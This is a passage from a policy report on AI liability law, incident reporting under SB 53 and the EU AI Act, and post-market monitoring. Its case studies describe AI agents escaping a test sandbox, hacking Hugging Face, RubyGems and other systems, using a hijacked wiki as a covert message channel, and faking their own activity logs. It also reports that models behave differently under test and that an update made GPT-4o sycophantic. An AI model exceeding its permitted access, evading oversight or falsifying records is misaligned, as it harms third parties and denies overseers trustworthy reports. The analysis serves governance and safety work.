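- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

Courts deciding whether a product was defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after release. None of this depends on neural networks or training compute, so the directive is nearly independent of AI architecture. However, one of its defences could favour new designs. In most member states, a company can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer of an unfamiliar kind of AI would find this easier to show than the developer of another chatbot.

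Only individuals can claim under the directive, so if an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company would have to claim under national law. A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier across the EU by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

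### American bills and lawsuits

Several state bills would go further than existing tort law. Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey assemblyman, and Weil describe three of them in an article on the Institute for Law & AI website. Macurdy's bill, A5090, would let the state attorney general seek penalties, compensation and punitive damages whenever a developer's AI engages in criminal conduct. Bills in New York and Rhode Island, which Weil helped design, cover acts by an AI that would be crimes or torts if a human committed them. If no user or intermediary intended the act or was negligent, the developer would be liable no matter how careful it had been.

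Proposals in Congress include bills to expand AI developers' liability and to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their tools make while assisting professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about the tools.

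American courts are applying older law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a jury verdict. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the best-known cases, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that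 the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Much of the argument is about what the company knew. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge refused to pause one case until the California cases finish. The judge reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about users harming themselves and users harming others. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

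Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and Iowa added a count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Cases against social media companies may indicate how these suits could go. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against such companies for harm to minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports.

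In their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups ask a California court for an injunction, an order that would make the five developers change their conduct, instead of damages. If the court grants one, it would be using tort law's usual setting, the courtroom, for ex ante regulation.

### Computer crime by AI agents

A person who breaks into a company's servers commits a crime. The law is less clear when an AI agent does it without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes several kinds of unauthorised computer access and lets victims sue for their losses.

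Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, found no court ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They see a possible case under a provision on recklessness, because a developer that disables safeguards on a capable hacking model and leaves it some connection to the internet may be disregarding a known risk. But that provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, and engineers who thought their test environment was sealed did not intend any access.

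The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite do not quite solve this problem. One concerns a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers, and the other concerns a car manufacturer's remote software update. Both defendants meant to reach other people's computers, even if not to damage them.

In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a district court in March barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from helping Amazon customers (Wu, 2026). A later decision held that, on the facts presented, the user and not the AI tool was accessing the website. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) notes that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the website's servers. The same action by two agents could therefore have different legal consequences because their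 software runs in different places.

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, another Institute for Law & AI commentary, calls the case for applying the CFAA to developers "colorable", meaning plausible enough to argue. It urges prosecutors to make that case and Congress to amend the law to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence based on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. They would not have to prove that the system or any particular employee had a guilty mind. The defendant could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence could also apply when the victim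 did not want to sue. Slabe points out that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI after the break-in instead of going to court, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

### Does liability make people safer?

There is little evidence yet from AI, so the most useful studies concern aeroplanes and cars. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended American manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), used this age limit as a natural experiment. They found that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, although the probability should have risen if manufacturers' liability had been preventing accidents. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took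 more precautions, such as filing flight plans.

This result is evidence against the assumption that more liability always means more safety, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers. A manufacturer can do little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study mostly measured the behaviour of owners and pilots. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it in a day. Pilots can also protect themselves by flying more carefully, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product.

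Research on car insurance, by contrast, suggests that liability can reduce deaths. From the 1970s, some American states adopted no-fault systems, in which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and the right to sue the other driver is limited. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998. They estimated that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by around 6%. They also found that more widespread insurance increased deaths, which suggests that cover can weaken deterrence if premiums don't reflect how carefully people behave. The effect of no-fault laws is disputed, though. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reanalysed earlier data in 1986 and did not find that the laws increased fatal crashes.

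The aviation and motoring results both support the basic mechanism in Shavell's model. Pilots took more care when they had to bear more of the cost of accidents, and drivers seem to have taken less when they bore less of it. But these were common accidents with decades of statistics behind them, and neither study tested whether the fear of a lawsuit changes how a company designs a new technology or guards against a kind of harm that has never happened.

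### Liability in the five test cases

The main strength of liability is that a small team with a cheap system would be liable for the harm it caused from its first day, without any change in the law. The main weakness is that if the team had only a few million dollars, the threat of a lawsuit would give it almost no extra reason to prevent a billion-dollar accident. Punitive damages would not help, because the team could not pay those either. Compulsory insurance might help, but someone would have to determine which small teams were dangerous enough to need it, which would bring back the problem of choosing a trigger.

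It is difficult to determine who caused a continual learner's dangerous behaviour. The developer might blame what the system learned in a customer's office, while the customer might blame the original design. European courts would have some guidance under the revised directive, which requires them to consider a product's ability to learn and allows them to hold a manufacturer liable for later defects that were within the manufacturer's control. An American claimant suing for negligence would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the change.

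A group of hundreds of small models creates a similar dispute among more parties. If no single model was defective and only the combination was dangerous, the obvious defendant is the company that assembled the group, which may have few assets. A claim against the makers of the individual models would be harder, because each could argue that the accident would have happened without its model. The New York and Rhode Island approach, which holds the developer responsible when nobody further down the chain was at fault, works less well with a hundred developers.

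People can often see what an unreadable system did, even if they cannot see why. That is enough under strict liability, as long as the claimant can connect the system to the injury. Unreadable reasoning would be a bigger obstacle to negligence and failure-to-warn claims. Lawyers can now search a company's records for warning signs, and those records may include a model's chain of thought. If nobody can read the system's reasoning, lawyers will find fewer signs, and the company can more easily say it did not know of the danger. The European presumptions were written for this kind of difficulty, but they help only individuals claiming for the harms that the directive covers.

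Product liability law suits internal systems poorly because the developer has not supplied a product to anyone. Negligence law still applies to harm outside the company, but American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which could rule out many claims over a trading system that disrupted a market. Victims also may not know whom to sue. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, and that two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic reviewed its own records.

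## Mandatory incident reporting as early warning

A company can't sue if it doesn't know that an AI agent has broken into its servers. Mandatory incident reporting addresses this by requiring the agent's developer, which has the records, to tell a public authority what happened. Its main purpose is to let people learn about a danger while the accidents are still small.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

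To a safety engineer, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a flaw in the barrier around a test environment. If an AI agent gets through the flaw, the event is a near miss if staff stop the agent before it does any damage, and an incident if it damages another company's servers. Laws and databases use these words more loosely. The OECD's automated monitor of news stories, for example, counted a fault that stopped people uploading files to ChatGPT for about four hours as an AI incident (OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026)).

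Voluntary databases depend on what journalists notice and volunteers submit. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. That is a rise of 55%, but it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. As Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain, a count mixes three quantities. Roughly:

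number of reports = incidents per use × amount of use × share reported

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the share reported stayed the same, 362 incidents would mean that each use had become safer.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles those cars drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate per mile. Abraham and colleagues had a much thinner record from news stories, with 75 incidents in more than ten years and an average reporting delay of 170 days. A reporting duty for frontier AI would not by itself produce a rate, and California's SB 53 does not require any figure comparable to miles driven.

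### From detection to correction

Somebody has to detect an event and report it. The authority then has to work out the cause and warn everyone exposed to it, and somebody has to fix the problem. Aviation and nuclear power have both had disasters because one of these steps failed after people had seen the danger.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

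In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the programme. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The distinction makes sense because accidents are hard to hide, while near misses often go unnoticed unless the people involved report them. Reports to NASA are voluntary, but a separate rule requires operators to notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents.

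The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeated an operator error that engineers had already warned about. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at only 9% of full power and they found the valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote memos warning that the same mistake could be far more serious at higher power. The company did not send clear new instructions to other plants. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of them, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, running at 97% power. Operators again cut back the water, and about half the core melted. Later that year the industry founded an institute to analyse such events and circulate the lessons.

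The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that even a warning that reaches everyone may not prevent another accident. On 28 October 2018, pilots of a Lion Air MAX struggled with software that kept pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor. They landed safely, but their maintenance report left out some of the most important symptoms. The next day the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. Within ten days Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

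### How much warning reports can give

A simple model shows when reporting is likely to help. Suppose that precursors, meaning smaller failures of the kind that could warn of a catastrophe, happen at an average rate of *p* a year, and that developers report a share *r* of them. Catastrophes happen at rate *c*. If the events are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that a reported precursor comes before the first catastrophe is

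*rp* / (*rp* + *c*)

This is because reported precursors arrive at rate *rp*, so they make up that fraction of all the events that could come first.

If there are 20 precursors for every catastrophe and 30% of the precursors are reported, the chance of a warning is 6/7, or 86%. With only one precursor per catastrophe, the chance is 0.3/1.3, or 23%, and even perfect reporting would raise it only to 50%. If officials need three reports before they take a danger seriously, the chance that all three come before a catastrophe is the same fraction cubed, which is 63% in the first example and about 1% in the second.

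A reporting rule that applies to any AI architecture can still become much less useful after a paradigm shift, because its value depends on how many small failures a technology produces for each large one. A new kind of AI that worked almost perfectly until it failed badly would give little warning, however well legislators had drafted the rule.

The assumption of independence may also be too generous. A more capable system might be both more dangerous and better at hiding its failures, which would raise *c* and lower *r*. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to minimise the problem. The formula also leaves out how long a government takes to act after the warning.

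### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards but meant to keep the models off the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board for sharing discoveries, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part.

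OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but its account shows that the company had an earlier warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those observations were, and they let testing resume after making repairs. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later.

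Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and this breach caused none of them. Late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to events that result in harm, according to a legislative analysis reproduced in California Compute (2025).

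The remaining category is deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and their analysis also applies to New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. The law also excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as excluded, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it was meant to measure hacking ability, and the statute's wording supports them. They think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

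Evidence of deception came later, on 26 August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, Mission Local reports, found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. By then the state had been saying for more than two weeks that no report was due. A developer applying the law must likewise judge whether an event involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe before anyone has investigated properly.

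The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Under the text of SB 53 on AGORA, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may amend the report if they learn more, but they don't have to.

### European coverage and other unreported incidents

The deadlines differ more than the state definitions do. New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. The EU AI Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also requires follow-up reports.

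The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader than California's in some ways. It covers any death or serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly, whereas California's covers only harm that fits one of its categories. The EU definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

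Even so, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI gives two main reasons. First, legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, where "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither the guidelines nor the Code of Practice binds a court. Second, the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may bring the incident within the law, but a similar attack by unreleased models alone might fall outside it.

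OpenAI reported the breach to the Commission's AI Office. However, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company did not formally report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). RubyGems had to close registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

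OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission received a report about this but would not say when, and no US law required disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. SB 53 covered neither this incident nor the cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

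In October the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

These cases suggest that *p* is high for today's agents. Schwab and colleagues cite 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in ten evaluation runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. For now, *r* is the weaker term because the laws do not clearly require developers to report most of these events.

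### Proposed amendments to SB 53

Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a critical safety incident. The state's recommendations followed in November 2026 and go beyond reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had already asked for a stronger law in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

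The Institute for Law & AI's proposals would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not anyone comes to harm:

- unauthorised access to, copying of or changes to the weights of an unreleased model;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

People can observe all of these without determining whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe has risen. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they believed was material to public safety, public health or national security. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation. The law would also require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

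The Institute would also extend frontier developers' reporting duty to all their foundation models, including those still in training, rather than only those above the compute threshold. This would have removed one doubt about the Hugging Face breach, because public data do not establish whether the model mainly responsible was above the threshold.

A duty of this kind might have produced a warning before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days that agents had got round its restrictions in late May, California would have received the report by about mid-June, nearly a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the team that noticed the event would have had to recognise it as reportable, and in reality the people handling the outage were not aware of its significance. The state would also have needed someone who knew what follow-up questions to ask.

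The Institute therefore wants the Office of Emergency Services to have the power to compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish findings. Developers would keep evidence for five years. Voluntary investigations have been useful but limited. In one, METR and Redwood studied only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California already has some general powers, and its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But those powers do not guarantee a technical investigation after each serious incident.

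### Noise, cost and confidentiality

A broader duty could leave officials with too many trivial reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If agents attempt something forbidden thousands of times a day, reporting each attempt separately would be useless. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that how well the law works will depend partly on choices about how to sort incident information.

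Arnold and Llerena think regulators can keep the burden low by letting developers send a simple notice during an emergency, give details afterwards, and combine less urgent events in periodic reports. They seem right about the burden, at least for companies that already monitor their agents. It is less clear that a state emergency office could analyse the reports it received, since Davis-Besse showed that it is possible to have a report without understanding it.

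Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests and lets officials share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. But it does not authorise officials to share a report with other developers whose systems may have the same weakness. Those developers are left in much the same position as TWA's pilots in 1974. The Institute would allow confidential alerts to such companies and anonymised public findings.

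Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), although the company had disclosed its role voluntarily. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting.

The Institute suggests that the EU could protect companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does for pilots. Aviation did not grant complete immunity, which would weaken the incentives that liability creates. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near misses and leave companies liable for the harm their systems do. The protection would need some limit for repeated failures, because an AI company that keeps reporting the same escape without fixing it has more control over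 the problem than a tired pilot does.

### Reporting in the five test cases

A small team with a cheap system would have no duty to report under the state laws, because it would never have trained a model above the compute threshold. The Institute's amendment would not change this, because it extends the duty only to the smaller models of companies that already count as frontier developers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes another way to stay below the threshold. A design that does more computation at the time of use might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training for an ability that needs 10²⁶ in another design.

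A developer that lets anyone download its model might never learn about an incident involving it. Matias and Zhang recommend spreading reporting duties along the whole supply chain, which would include the companies that run the model. Victims can also report incidents. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. A duty on victims to report intrusions would apply regardless of how the attacking system worked, but victims often cannot tell that an AI was responsible, and some never notice the intrusion.

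A continual learner might produce many small failures, which should make early warning easier. But a report about one copy may not apply to the others. An alert about the 737 MAX was useful to every airline that flew it because the planes had the same software. If hundreds of copies of an AI system have learned different things in different offices, investigators would have to determine whether a fault came from the original design or later learning before they could tell who else was at risk. A correction might also stop working as the system kept changing.

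Each failure in a group of small models might look too minor to report. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Ten companies could each see one strange transaction without anyone noticing the pattern. Periodic reports would help if they went to a single authority in a common format, but Matias and Zhang note that no standards for AI incident reports exist yet.

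In the Hugging Face breach, the alarm that led OpenAI to its agents came from unusual use of credentials, which security staff can detect without reading a model's thoughts. But OpenAI's investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out why the agents had behaved as they did. This suggests that if models' reasoning became unreadable, developers could still report most of the events on the Institute's list, but would find it harder to explain them or to know whether a fix had dealt with the cause. The change would most weaken reporting under SB 53's deception category.

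The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was an internal system, and the outside world learned of it only because it attacked somebody. SB 53's reporting duty covers internal models, but only if they pass the compute threshold and the event meets the definition of an incident. A system that a company used only to trade on financial markets might cause no identifiable incident for years. The Institute proposes that large frontier developers report quarterly on risk from their internal models, with an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. A trading firm that had never trained a frontier model would not have to file these reports.

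## Monitoring AI systems after release

Post-market monitoring is a continuous search for patterns, including patterns in events too small to report individually. An incident report, by contrast, describes a single event that somebody has already recognised as serious. Monitoring could show, for example, that complaints about a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine have doubled since the last update. The EU AI Act defines post-market monitoring as everything providers do to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of their systems so that they can see when to act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*).

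Testing before release cannot replace monitoring afterward. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that failed at that rate would fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may be misleading.

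### From a plan to a correction

Monitoring starts with a plan that sets out which data the developer will collect, how often it will review them and which results would make it act. The data come from users' complaints, deployers (the organisations that use the system) and logs (automatic records of what the system did). The developer compares these data with the behaviour it expected from its tests or an earlier version. If something is wrong, the developer can correct the system, restrict who may use it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under EU law, recalling an AI system includes disabling copies that customers already have.

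OpenAI went through most of this cycle in a few days in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. After people complained, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The complaints exposed a problem that OpenAI had no release test for.

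### Duties in Europe and the United States

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes monitoring compulsory for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems.

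Article 72 applies according to what a system is for, which makes it one of the rules in force anywhere that depend least on architecture. A small team that sold a cheap hiring system with an entirely new design would have to monitor it. But the list of high-risk uses was a response to worries about discrimination and product safety, and it leaves out most of the ways a general-purpose system might cause a catastrophe.

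The Act also specifies what should follow from monitoring. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers (European Commission's *Article 20*). National authorities can order the same steps and set a deadline of up to 15 working days. Under Article 82 (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), they can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. That power would be valuable after a paradigm shift, when a new kind of system might meet every written requirement but fail in a way that none of them covers.

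Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* notes that Article 72 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, including for AI in regulated products. But the duty has little practical effect until the delayed high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028, because those rules include the requirements that providers are supposed to check through monitoring. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

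The Omnibus also dropped the binding template for monitoring plans that the Commission was due to adopt by February 2026. The Commission will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. Flexible plans should be easier to adapt to new AI designs, but regulators will find it harder to compare companies' data.

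Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories monitor what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, and must include the model's behaviour inside their own products. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and logging that protects privacy.

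Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must take whatever measures are necessary, up to recalling the model.

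The AI Office can enforce the EU AI Act by demanding documents, evaluating models and, in serious cases, requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

None of the three American state laws contains a comparable duty. Large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This implies some monitoring, but companies decide how much. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act does not equip the state to monitor risks from agents, open models or increasingly efficient models.

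### Side effects, Vioxx and medical AI

Decades of monitoring medical products after release have shown the risk of relying on voluntary reports. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects doctors reported with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The figure ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so an official with only the reports could not tell whether the true number of side effects was about six times the reported number or 50 times.

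Reporting at that rate would greatly weaken early warning for AI. In the earlier example with 20 precursors for every catastrophe, cutting the share reported from 30% to 6% would lower the chance of a warning from 86% to 55%. A developer that runs a model on its own servers should do much better than a busy doctor, because it can log every use automatically. But the log ends with the conversation, so the developer rarely learns whether somebody followed the model's advice and came to harm, whereas a doctor may see the patient again.

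Another lesson comes from Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck began selling in 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with a placebo. David Graham and colleagues, who studied the records of 1.4 million members of an American health plan, estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

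Individual reports were unlikely to reveal this. At the rates in the placebo trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would expect 0.75 of these events a year, compared with 0.39 if they took a placebo, and some older patients have heart attacks without the drug. Detecting the increase required a comparison group. Many harms from AI also require one. More than a billion people use AI, so some will be defrauded or have a mental health crisis after talking to a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

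Better data would not have been enough, though. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials of rofecoxib in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (2004) and found that the results available by the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. Merck kept selling the drug for almost four more years. A developer that monitors its own AI system has the same reason to prefer a reassuring explanation. This is an argument for giving outsiders access to the data and regulators the power to act. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there have that power.

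Vioxx is an imperfect guide to AI. The drug's chemistry did not change between 1999 and 2004, whereas a company may change its AI model several times a year. Health plans also have records of both prescriptions and heart attacks, but nobody has comparable records linking AI use to later outcomes. AI developers do have one advantage, since they can give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results within days. They would need to measure harm as well as how much people liked the product.

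Reports of problems with AI medical devices do not always show whether the AI contributed. Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about devices that use AI in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024). The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases (25%), and another 148 reports did not contain enough information to tell. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 such events and traced 82% of them to problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Testing a model in isolation would probably miss both kinds of problem.

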